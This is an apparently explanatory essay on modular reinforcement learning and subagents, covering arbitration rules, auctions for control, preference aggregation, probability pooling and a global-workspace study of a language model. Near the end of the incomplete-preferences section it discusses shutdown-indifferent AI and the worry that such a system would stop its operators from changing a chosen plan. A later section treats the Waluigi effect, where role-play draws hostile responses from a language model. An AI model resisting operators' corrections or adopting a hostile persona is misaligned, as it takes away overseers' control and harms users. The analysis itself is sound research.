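His own method, *W-learning*, gives control to the module that would lose the most if another module chose the action. Each module compares the reward it predicted for its favoured action with the reward it gets when another module is in control, and its strength moves towards the difference. Here the charging module loses 0.1 from the detour and the cleaning module loses 0.9 from the direct route, so the cleaning module wins. The module in control doesn't update its strength. If it did, its loss would be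 zero, so its strength would fall until another module took over, and the contest would never end.

Humphrys also tried a learned switch. Each module sends only the name of an action, and a separate learner uses the overall score to work out which module's action to take in each situation.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-written fixed priority | 8.612 |
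| W-learning | 13.446 |
| Learned switch | 13.641 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.313 |

In theory, W-learning should have beaten the rule that picks the action with the highest Q-value. According to Humphrys, it didn't because his house contained few conflicts like the one about the detour. Nearly all the modules worked by heading towards or away from something, so two actions that were almost equally good for one module were usually moves in similar directions, and almost equally good for the other modules too. Humphrys also ran a separate evolutionary search for each rule to find the reward sizes that gave the best overall score. The searches ended with different rewards, so the difference in scores may not be due to the rules alone.

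### Adding up the values

*Greatest-mass Q-learning* takes every module into account at every step. It adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the largest sum:

chosen action = argmaxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The sums for the two routes are 1.1 and 1.9, so the robot takes the detour. This rule can also select an action that no module ranks first, which is useful when a compromise is possible and harmful when it is not.

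Suppose the robot stands between the dock and the kitchen. Docking gives the charging module a reward of 10 and the cleaning module 0, and cleaning reverses these rewards. Either action ends the episode, so the robot can do only one. It can also wait for a step, which gives both modules 0. If each module learns by ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.6, it assigns waiting a value of 0.6 times the best value it could get at the next step, or 0.6 × 10 = 6.

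| Action | Charging module | Cleaning module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The robot waits. At the next step the values are the same, so it waits again, and it goes on waiting for ever.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call such a situation an *attractor* in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. They show that, for two rewards r₁ and r₂, the robot will stay put if the discount factor is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). With equal rewards, any discount factor above 0.5 is enough. The case resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water, except that the robot stops because waiting has a higher value than either docking or cleaning, not because those two are tied. Laroche and colleagues note that adding randomness would not help.

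A robot can get stuck even if it can't stand still. Laroche and colleagues studied a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate module for each piece of fruit and each ghost. In one position, the player can keep moving around a two-by-two square with fruit on every side and never eat any of it.

### Who has control at the next step

Ordinary Q-learning calculates each module's values as if that module alone would choose every later action. Humphrys describes such a module figuratively as one that "believes itself to be the entire nervous system". In the table, the charging module's 6 is correct only if the robot docks at the next step, and the cleaning module's 6 is correct only if it cleans, so they can't both be right.

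Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the sum but change how the modules learn. Instead of Q-learning, each module uses a method called Sarsa. After the robot takes action a in situation s and arrives in s′, the two methods move Qᵢ(s, a) towards different targets:

- Q-learning: rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′), which uses the module's own favourite next action;
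- Sarsa: rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a*), where a* is the action that the robot really takes next.

Suppose the modules start with the values in the table and switch to Sarsa. The robot waits and then chooses to wait again, so each module's target for waiting is 0 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Once the values reach this target, the sum for waiting is 7.2, and the robot stops waiting because docking and cleaning are each worth 10. If it breaks the tie by docking, the charging module's value for waiting settles at 6 and the cleaning module's at 0. Their sum is now correct, since waiting one step and then docking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

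Russell and Zimdars report that the robot as a whole reaches an optimal policy if every module learns by Sarsa, but not if every module learns by Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues add the condition that each module observes the full situation. If a module observes only part of it, the robot's next action may depend on things the module doesn't observe, and the module's values may never settle. One can avoid this problem by having each module calculate its values as if the robot's later actions will be random. In the example, waiting would then be worth 2.5 to each module, so the robot would act at once. But modules that use this method are bad at planning ahead.

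In the game, the best learning method depended on the discount factor. At 0.9, modules that learned by ordinary Q-learning did very badly because the player got stuck. Two deep networks that each had to learn the whole game stopped improving at around 20 points out of a possible 37.5 or so, and modules that learned from the joint policy did considerably better. At 0.4, ordinary Q-learning scored best of all, since a module that gives little weight to later rewards gains little by waiting. However, a low discount factor also makes distant fruit hard to detect when the rewards are noisy. In the noisy version of the game, joint-policy learning at 0.9 beat ordinary Q-learning at 0.4 even when the joint-policy learner's rewards had 100 times as much noise variance.

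### A common scale

Now suppose someone triples the charging module's rewards. Docking is then worth 30 to it and waiting 18, while the cleaning module's values stay the same. Under ordinary Q-learning, the sums are 30 for docking, 10 for cleaning and 24 for waiting, so the robot docks. Learning from the joint policy gives sums of 30, 10 and 18, so the robot docks in that case too.

This is the right choice if the owner cares three times as much about the battery as about the floor. But the charging module's programmer may only have counted in smaller units, which would give the same sum. The method therefore works only if all the modules measure their rewards on a common scale.

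In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) studied a rabbit in a grid world that looks for food and avoids a wolf, with one module for each task. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as might happen if another team had written that module, the rabbit that chose actions by summing its modules' values settled at a clearly lower score.

They also cite a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no arbitration rule for three or more actions can have all of these properties:

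- it works for any set of modules;
- it chooses an action whenever every module prefers that action;
- its choice between two actions does not depend on whether some other action is available;
- rescaling one module's values makes no difference;
- no module always gets its way.

The proof applies Kenneth Arrow's result about voting. Summing violates the fourth property, and always following the same module violates the last.

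Simpkins and Isbell also gave up the last one, but in favour of a special arbitrator. Like Humphrys's learned switch, it has its own reward and learns which module to obey in each situation. The rabbit's arbitrator received 0 for meeting the wolf, 1 for finding food and 0.5 for any other step. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 did not lower the arbitrator's score. When the modules' rewards had comparable scales, the arbitrator did only about as well as summing, even though its reward was the score the experimenters used to compare the methods. Its advantage is therefore that it can combine modules from different authors, not that it makes better choices in general.

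The drawback is that somebody has to write an overall reward, which is easy to get wrong. Humphrys once wrote one for his house robot that made jumping in and out of the plug non-stop the best strategy. A designer who knows only the subtasks' order of importance can use the method in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which transforms the subtasks' rewards and values before adding them up, so that the sum follows that order. A lower-ranked module can then choose only among actions that are good enough for the modules above it.

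### Auctions for control

Another approach is to make modules pay for control. In John Holland's 1985 *bucket brigade*, modules bid at each step, and the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the module that acted before it. In 1996 Eric Baum observed that a module's best bid should equal the Q-value of its action. His *Hayek machine* ran an economy of such modules, adding new ones and removing any that ran out of money.

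Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, found no earlier proof that such an economy could reach the best policy for the whole system, and designed one for which they could prove a result. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Its profit is

r + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now),

where r is the reward that the system as a whole gets for the action.

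Suppose one module can drive the cleaning robot from the kitchen to the hall, and another can plug it in there, which earns a reward of 10. The plugging module should bid 10 for control in the hall. The driving module earns no reward, but it will receive 0.6 × 10 = 6 when the plugging module takes over, so it should bid 6 in the kitchen. These bids are the Q-values of the two actions for the whole robot. Each module needs to consider only the current sale and the next one, but the driving module's bid still reflects the reward for plugging in.

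In a one-off auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, it is always best to bid what the item is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Linking the auctions weakens this guarantee. If the plugging module has no serious rival, it can bid 100 and pay almost nothing. The driving module would then expect to receive 60, and bids in the kitchen would rise to match. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They fix it by creating at least two copies of every module. The copies value control equally, so when they bid correctly, the top two bids are equal and the winner pays what it bid.

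Chang and colleagues prove that when each module has a copy, every module bidding its true Q-value is a Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium can also be bad for the system. If control is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, it is also an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to outbid it. Copies make this outcome less likely by giving every winner a close competitor, but the paper leaves open how these economies behave while their modules are learning.

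Their experiments suggest that the payment scheme matters a lot. In one, the system had to move right along a chain of states, with a reward of 0.8 only at the end. Without copies of its modules, it failed to learn the best policy under all three payment schemes they tried. The system that learned fastest had copies and gave the previous winner what the current winner paid, which was the second-highest bid. When the previous winner received the highest bid instead, a bubble formed even with copies, and the module for moving left outbid the one for moving right. Copies do not remove such bubbles completely, because the modules draw their bids at random from a learned distribution, so two copies rarely bid the same amount.

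In a two-room task, the modules were ready-made skills for opening a door and reaching a green or a blue goal. When the experimenters moved the reward from the green goal to the blue, the auction system adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills. More of the single network's weights changed, and by larger amounts, perhaps because adjusting one choice disturbed the others. Chang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

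The auction provides a common scale only because all the money comes from one overall reward. If the robot has to weigh charging against cleaning, its designer must still decide how much each is worth before the bidding starts. The bidders, like the critic in an actor-critic learner, would probably count as subagents on Kenton and colleagues' test, because while they are learning they would change their bids if control brought them different profits.

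### Competing bodily needs

Living things also have to weigh competing needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether giving each need its own module helps. Their simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It could see the three-by-three block of squares around it and four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or body water. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The animal could raise a level only by going where the matching resource was plentiful, while the other three levels kept falling.

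One version of the animal had a single network, with a reward that combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks that together had as many trainable parameters as the single network, about 1.09 million. Each of the four received the same inputs but a reward for only one need, and the animal chose the action with the largest Q-value summed across the four networks.

Learning systems usually start with a period of mostly random actions to explore their environment. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single network improved as the period got longer, but the modular animal matched or beat the best single networks with a period of only 1 step. The researchers suggest that each module's actions help the others explore. When the animal goes to a new corner for water, the module for food learns about a place it would not have chosen.

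In the other test, the experimenters changed the animal's body halfway through the 30,000 steps by fixing one level at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. The single-network animal lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular animal kept them stable.

Part of this difference may come from the reward formula. The single network's reward was the fall in D = √(Σ dᵢ⁴), where dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target. If the other levels are on target, bringing one level from 2 units away to 1 gives a reward of √16 − √1 = 3. If another level is stuck 15 units away, the same improvement gives only √(15⁴ + 16) − √(15⁴ + 1), or about 0.03. A module's reward for this improvement is 3 in both cases. So when one level was far from its target, the single network got almost no reward for improving the others. The comparison would have been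 fairer if the single network's reward had been the sum of the four modules' rewards.

Dulberg and colleagues call their environment a toy. The needs did not affect one another and all had the same target, and the resources never ran out. The modules used ordinary Q-learning, which wrongly assumes that each module will choose the next action itself, though a discount factor of 0.5 probably limited the resulting error. The researchers chose that value because it worked best for the single network.

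*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested modular agents in a variety of simulated environments. The agents again explored better and were more robust to change, and they also coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. The paper suggests that these advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". That is possible, but a design's success in simulation is weak evidence that evolution produced it.

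### Dividing up newer learners

Dulberg and colleagues proposed replacing the simple sum with an arbitrator that learns to reweight the drives as circumstances change. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) instead applies arbitration to continual learning, where a system has to keep learning as its tasks change. Its modules are variants of the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. They differ in how they learn rather than in their goals, so the arbitrator has to determine which estimate is most reliable.

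During training, *Strategy Masking* (2025) splits the reward and the resulting Q-values into several dimensions, some of which represent particular kinds of behaviour. After training, a designer can suppress the dimension for an unwanted behaviour. If the cleaning robot kept returning to a nearly full dock, for example, its designer could remove the charging values from the sum and leave the cleaning values unchanged. This works only if the unwanted behaviour has its own dimension, so the designer has to anticipate it before training.

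## Combining subagents with different preferences

Arbitration gives a system one action at a time, but those actions may not make sense together. For example, a system might pay a small fee to swap tea for coffee and then pay again to swap back, leaving it with the same tea and less money. The usual way to rule this out is to give the whole system a single utility function. When the parts have different preferences, it isn't obvious what that function should be, or whether the system needs one. Writers on the subject call the parts subagents, usually without testing whether they are agents, so "members" is a safer word here.

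### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer in 1955. Suppose that every member ranks gambles by expected utility, that the members agree on the probabilities, and that the group ranks gambles by expected utility too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

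U(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o),

apart from an added constant that makes no difference to its choices. Adding up modules' action values applies the same idea to single actions.

For example, a group of two members might choose between two options. The first option is worth 3 to the first member and 1 to the second, and the second option reverses these values. With equal weights of 1, both options score 4 and the group is indifferent. With weights of 0.6 for the first member and 0.4 for the second, the options score 2.2 and 1.8, so the group chooses the first option. The theorem doesn't determine which weights are right, and the members' utilities, like the modules' rewards, need a common scale.

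The members might prefer to toss a coin, which gives each of them 2 on average. But the group can't strictly prefer the coin toss to both options, because the value of a gamble lies between the values of its possible results. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, sees this as a sign that the sum leaves something out. If two people care only about how much cake they get, their merged agent must either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent about who gets it, in which case even the tiniest bribe can sway it. The sum can't represent a preference for fairness. The loser of a coin toss also has good reason to break the deal, and members can gain by exaggerating how much they want something.

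Ngo's critics reply that members who bargain well will end up maximising a weighted sum of their utilities anyway. This holds if no member can do better without another doing worse, and if the members can also agree on lotteries. Someone who values every slice equally should also accept a deal that gives all the cake to whoever is easier to supply, as long as she expects more cake on average. Ngo answers that this assumes the members can build any joint agent they like. In a marriage or a federation of countries, putting one party in charge and telling it to weigh everyone's interests might be efficient, but the others would not trust it to keep doing so. Harsanyi's sum describes a group whose members are already committed to acting together, and it doesn't explain what keeps them committed.

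### A committee where everyone has a veto

A group can also make choices without having a utility function. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects. The committee keeps whichever of (3,1) and (1,3) it already has, because the first member vetoes trading (3,1) for (1,3) and the second vetoes the reverse.

Economists call the committee's preferences *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. If the committee were indifferent between (3,1) and (1,3), it would trade (3,1) for a version of (1,3) with a small bonus for both members, say (1.1,3.1). It would refuse this trade because the first member would drop from 3 to 1.1.

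Nobody can lead the committee into a sure loss, because it accepts no trade that lowers any member's utility. No series of trades can therefore leave it with something that every member likes less than what it had at the start. For example, it would never pay money to swap tea for coffee and then swap back.

Wentworth also argues the converse, that if a system's preferences among finitely many options contain no cycles, some committee would make the same trades. One can construct the committee by placing the options in a space with several dimensions so that the system prefers B to A exactly when B is higher on every dimension. Each dimension is then one member's utility. The smallest number of dimensions that works is the size of the smallest possible committee, which is two for the example above.

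Wentworth's main example of a real system like this is a financial market. Traders will accept a deal that leaves none of them worse off, but they won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth. How much each trader owns affects what the market does next, even if prices and total holdings look the same. The market's preferences therefore depend on its history, and he says that it has no utility function in general, though the economics literature seems to lack a general proof. He suggests that human behaviour is similar and would bet that a brain contains several optimisers negotiating with one another. He expects that an AI will someday be able to check this by working out a person's preferences from a full map of the connections in her brain.

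The construction produces a committee for any suitable pattern of choices, so it can't show that the system contains such members. A person may be unable to rank two jobs because she knows too little about them, not because parts of her disagree. The preferences also don't determine what the committee does if it holds neither option and has to pick one. That depends on how the committee works internally, which the construction leaves out.

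Wentworth's argument covers only choices with certain outcomes. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* has a related result for choices under uncertainty. If we take standard axioms for expected utility and drop the requirement that preferences be complete, we get a set of expected utilities instead of one. In general, these utilities may depend on the state of the world as well as the outcome.

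### Agreeing in advance

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee whose members have vetoes often misses gains that all of them could share. If the only options are (3,1) and (1,3), no such gain exists, because every swap helps one member and hurts the other. But suppose there is a third option worth (2,0). Both members prefer (3,1) to (2,0), while (1,3) is not comparable with either option.

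Suppose the committee is equally likely to start with (2,0) or (1,3). If it starts with (2,0), it will get one offer, to swap for (1,3). If it starts with (1,3), it will get one offer, to swap for (3,1). In each case, the member who would lose from the swap vetoes it, so the committee keeps what it has, and each member's expected utility is 1.5. If both members promise in advance not to use their vetoes, the committee ends up with (1,3) or (3,1), and each member expects 2. The agreement leaves the chance of ending with (1,3) at one half and replaces (2,0) with (3,1), which both members prefer.

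If the committee starts with (1,3) three times out of four, the same promises would lower the second member's expected utility from 2.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell fix this by making the promises random, so that the first member always gives way but the second gives way with probability 1/3. The chance of ending with (1,3) stays at 3/4, and the members' expected utilities rise from 1.25 and 2.25 to 1.5 and 2.5.

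They claim that such a gain is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is comparable with neither. A committee that keeps making such agreements will stop only when its preferences no longer have this pattern, and preferences without this pattern fit a single utility function. The members would therefore have a reason to become one utility maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell don't claim their argument is fully rigorous. The subagents in it ignore future trades when they vote but consider them when they sign the agreement. This is odd for one person but makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the preferences beforehand. The subagents must also have the same beliefs about which offers will come. Real agreements take time and effort to make, and subagents with private information may fail to reach one that would benefit them all.

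### Choosing whole plans

A critic of *Why Not Subagents?* objected that its argument covers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, in which the agent decides whether to veto each trade without considering what comes next. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops an alternative in which the agent compares whole plans. The agent rejects any plan that is worse than another available plan or was worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier.

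Suppose an agent holds (2,0) and can reach (3,1) only by first accepting (1,3). The veto committee refuses the first swap and stays at (2,0). A planner sees that (3,1) is better than (2,0) for both members, so it will not stay at (2,0), though it may end at either (1,3) or (3,1).

Now suppose that the agent starts with (3,1) and can swap it for (1,3) and then for (2,0). A careless agent might accept both swaps because neither makes it clearly worse off, and end with something worse than (3,1). The planner refuses the last swap because it could have kept (3,1). The essay proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, so incomplete preferences don't force an agent into bad plans. Under stated conditions, the result extends to choices with uncertain outcomes.

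Wentworth replied that the planner may behave just like an agent with complete preferences once it has picked a plan. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* treats this as harmless, because the agent could have picked a different plan at the start. It also proves that if the options fall into groups, and two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same group, the agent always keeps at least as many options open as there are groups. This holds even if new options appear, provided no chance events are involved. In the example, (3,1) and (2,0) form one group and (1,3) the other, so two final options stay open.

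The dispute matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that they neither resist nor seek shutdown. Wentworth worries that a system following the planning rule would settle at the start on a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then stop its operators from changing this. The theorems don't remove this worry, because they concern which plans are acceptable at the start, and an operator needs to know what the system will do after choosing one.

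### Conflict inside an agent

In all of these models, the members' preferences are fixed and someone else has set the rules. Ngo argues that a theory of agency should also explain how goals inside one agent compete. The biggest obstacle to achieving a goal is often another of the agent's goals, as when someone wants both to finish a book and to go out every evening. He argues that if a goal can learn from experience, it will develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts.

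Ngo's second reason is that he sees similar patterns in a person's drives, in companies and in countries, and wants a *scale-free* theory, meaning one that applies to them all. The researchers who want a theory of hierarchical agency have a similar aim. In the discussion of *Hierarchical Agency*, a random crowd is an example of a group such a theory would leave out, because the crowd is easier to predict from the behaviour of its members.

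Ngo thinks that neither of the two main theories of agency is complete. Expected utility theory separates beliefs from goals and doesn't explain where either comes from. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats both as predictions. When a prediction fails, an agent can revise it or act to make it come true, and a prediction too rigid to revise works as a goal. But Ngo doubts that active inference can yet describe how goals within one agent bargain or compete. It treats the parts of an agent as cooperating and only separate agents as acting strategically, which gives one level a special status.

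His own sketch, *coalitional agency*, has the members of an agent trade predictions in a market, bid for control of actions, and vote on values. He chose these mechanisms because they can give members an incentive to be honest. He conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions together would often arrive at something similar, but he hasn't proved this and describes parts of the sketch as half-formed. Another problem is that a group can reach inconsistent judgments by majority vote even if each voter is consistent.

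### Pooling probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out one part of such a theory mathematically. They represent each member by a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes, and the whole by a mixture of these distributions. The weights βᵢ sum to one, and there are two standard ways to mix:

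- *linear pooling* takes the weighted average, P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o);
- *logarithmic pooling* multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to sum to one, so P(o) is proportional to Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ.

If each member's utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), converting Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool. Many neural networks end with a step of this kind, adding up scores for each possible output and converting the totals into probabilities.

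Lee and colleagues use log Pᵢ(o), the *log score*, as a member's welfare if outcome o occurs. A member gains from joining if its expected log score is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

Δᵢ = Σₒ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σₒ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o) > 0.

Suppose two members with equal weights assign the probabilities (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) and (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) to three outcomes. The logarithmic pool first takes the geometric mean for each outcome, which is √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04 for the first two and 0.90 for the third. Dividing these by their sum, 0.98, gives about (0.041, 0.041, 0.918). The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.90).

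| Distribution that outcomes follow | Each member's expected log score |
|---|---|
| The member's own | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool | −0.360 |
| Linear pool | −0.417 |

Both members gain from the logarithmic pool because it makes their shared favourite more likely.

The linear pool can never do this. Drawing an outcome from it is the same as picking a member at random, in proportion to its weight, and drawing from that member's distribution. Outcomes drawn from a distribution get their highest expected log score from that same distribution. The weighted average of the members' gains is therefore never above zero, so if one member gains, another must lose. The average is below zero unless all the members agree.

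If A and B are the only possible outcomes, two members who disagree about their probabilities cannot both gain from a logarithmic pool either. Suppose they give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The pool's probability always lies between the two, and here it is about 0.71. Both members score better when A is more likely, so the first gains and the second loses. For both to gain, the member with the lower probability for A would have to favour A and the other would have to favour B, which is impossible.

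Lee and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, groups of any size can exist in which every member gains, but not every group can achieve this. For example, two members might have the distributions (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Each member gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a probability above 0.90, and no choice of weights does that for either member. With equal weights, each member's score falls from −0.39 to −1.70. In this model, members who want very different things may do best on their own.

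The results also give little information about which members a given system has. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of members from two up, any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of that many different members. Requiring every member to gain is stricter, but even then, an agent that gains from joining a group may have parts that lose. For example, a person might benefit from joining a hard-working team while the part of her that wants sleep does not.

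### Whether a probability is a preference

The log score makes sense as a measure of welfare only if an agent prefers the outcomes to which it gives high probability. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent may not want rain. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by citing active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts what it wants to bring about, and language model training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next.

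Training, however, adjusts the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text. The welfare measure takes a member's probabilities as fixed and rates outcomes by how well they suit that member. A model that learns to predict reports of earthquakes accurately has not learned to want earthquakes. The assumption is more plausible when the outcomes are the model's own words, which it samples from its distribution, but this shows only what the model tends to do. On Kenton and colleagues' test, a tendency counts as a goal only if it would change when its consequences changed.

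Oddly, the assumption also means that either member in the example with three outcomes would do much better alone by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them. This gives its favourite outcome a probability of about 0.99. The first member's score would rise from −0.375 to −0.126, far more than it gains from pooling. Its original distribution was therefore a poor choice by its own standard. A member can gain from a pool only if the pool is less spread out than its own distribution, so part of the apparent benefit of cooperation comes from being more predictable.

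The impossibility for two outcomes depends on the same assumption. Suppose again that the members give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 and the pool gives it 0.71, but that the first member wants A and the second wants B. Both are better off under the pool. Lee and colleagues' general definition allows this because it keeps beliefs separate from welfare. They only later set welfare equal to the log score.

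### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the *Waluigi effect*, named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. People who train a language model to be helpful sometimes find that hostile responses become easier to get, often through role-play. In the theory, "Luigi" is a benevolent member of the pool and "Waluigi" is a member with opposing preferences.

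In the paper, a member's profile is its log probabilities minus their average under the pool, and two members pull in opposite directions if their profiles are negatively correlated. A small change in the weights changes the pool's log probabilities by roughly the sum of each member's profile times its change in weight. Raising Luigi's weight therefore shifts the pool in Luigi's direction. If the pool has to shift less than this, something must offset the rise.

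Suppose the members differ only on a scale from hostile to friendly. Luigi is at +1, a milder friendly member is at +0.5, and Waluigi is at −0.5. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and the pool must stay the same, the milder member has to lose 0.15 and Waluigi has to gain 0.05. The weights still sum to one, and the shifts cancel: 0.10 × 1 − 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0. But if the other friendly member is also at +1, it can lose 0.10, and Waluigi's weight need not change.

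The theorem is an inequality that allows both possibilities, so it doesn't show that promoting Luigi always strengthens Waluigi. Lee and colleagues draw that stronger conclusion for a case with only one opposed member, in which no friendly member loses weight, but this case cannot arise under their conditions. The weights must sum to one, so if Luigi gains weight and no friendly member loses any, Waluigi must lose some. The pool then shifts too far towards Luigi to stay within the limit.

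The limit on the overall shift is an assumption. Lee and colleagues motivate it by noting that engineers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour during further training. If training makes the whole model much friendlier, the pool has moved beyond the limit and nothing has to offset Luigi's rise.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed set of bad outcomes and a small budget for changing the pool, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of those outcomes by more than reinforcing Luigi alone. This too is an approximation for small changes. They describe "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of a probability model, which need not match any circuit or character inside a real network. To use the result, an engineer would first have to find the hostile direction in a trained model, because the theorem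 assumes it is already known.

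## Shared information and the unity of one agent

Arbitration and pooling combine what the parts of a system favour, but the parts also need one another's information. For example, if the cleaning robot is in the kitchen and its camera module detects that someone has shut the door, the cleaning module needs this information because the robot can't reach any other room, and the charging module needs it because the dock is in the hall. A designer could connect every module to every other, but ten modules would need 90 one-way links. The designer could instead use a single shared channel. Modules compete to write to it, and all of them can read whatever is written. Some researchers think a channel like this explains how a brain with many specialised parts can work as one mind.

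### From blackboards to workspaces

Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s, was an early system with a shared channel. Its modules shared a data structure called a *blackboard*. One module grouped sounds into syllables, another proposed words that fitted the syllables, and another used grammar to predict which words might come next. Each wrote its guesses on the blackboard with a credibility rating, and the others could build on them. No module's code depended on which other modules existed, so programmers could add or remove one without rewriting the rest. The modules competed for processing time, and a scheduler ran whichever step looked most promising.

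The psychologist Bernard Baars applied a similar idea to the brain in 1988. In his *global workspace theory*, specialised processors for vision, language or movement work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. A blackboard can hold many guesses, but the workspace has room for very little, so the processors compete for entry. The winning content goes to all the processors, and in the theory this is what it means for the person to be conscious of it. The theory can explain why people concentrating on one thing may not notice a person in a gorilla suit.

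Goyal and colleagues built such a workspace into neural networks in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). At each step, the network scores how relevant each module's information is, and only the modules with the highest scores write to a few memory slots. All the modules then read from the slots. The network learns the rules for writing and reading during training. The workspace also takes less computation than direct exchange between every pair of modules. With 100 modules, direct exchange takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons, while a workspace with eight slots takes 800 to write and 800 to read. On several tasks, the workspace did at least as well as direct exchange.

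### A workspace inside a language model

Ordinary language models have no built-in workspace, but training might produce one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for one, mainly in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer of the network reads and updates. The researchers wanted to find the patterns in these numbers that represent things the model could put into words.

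They calculated how a tiny change in the stream h at layer ℓ and position t would affect the last layer, at that position and at every later position t′. They then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t).

The researchers multiply the stream by J, then apply the model's usual final step, which turns numbers into scores for tokens. This gives a ranked list of words that the current state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging removes patterns that lead to a word in only one context. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*, and they call the part of the model's activity it picks out the *J-space*.

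In most of their tests, they swapped one concept in the J-space for another. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

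If the model broadcasts its concepts, swapping one concept for another should affect many different operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. However, over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not capture how it represents them.

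Other processes did not depend on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, a model with "Spanish" swapped for "French" said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used different information to write in the language than to answer questions about it.

The J-space is also small. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, and about 25 of its patterns are active at a time. Many of these are near-synonyms or belong to one topic. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, across all layers combined.

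Competition for entry is harder to establish. In the brain, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either fades or suddenly triggers widespread activity, which neuroscientists call *ignition*. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the neural version of Baars's theory asked for a test of ignition in the model. Gurnee and colleagues later gave the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity settled near one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but it does not show that different modules were competing.

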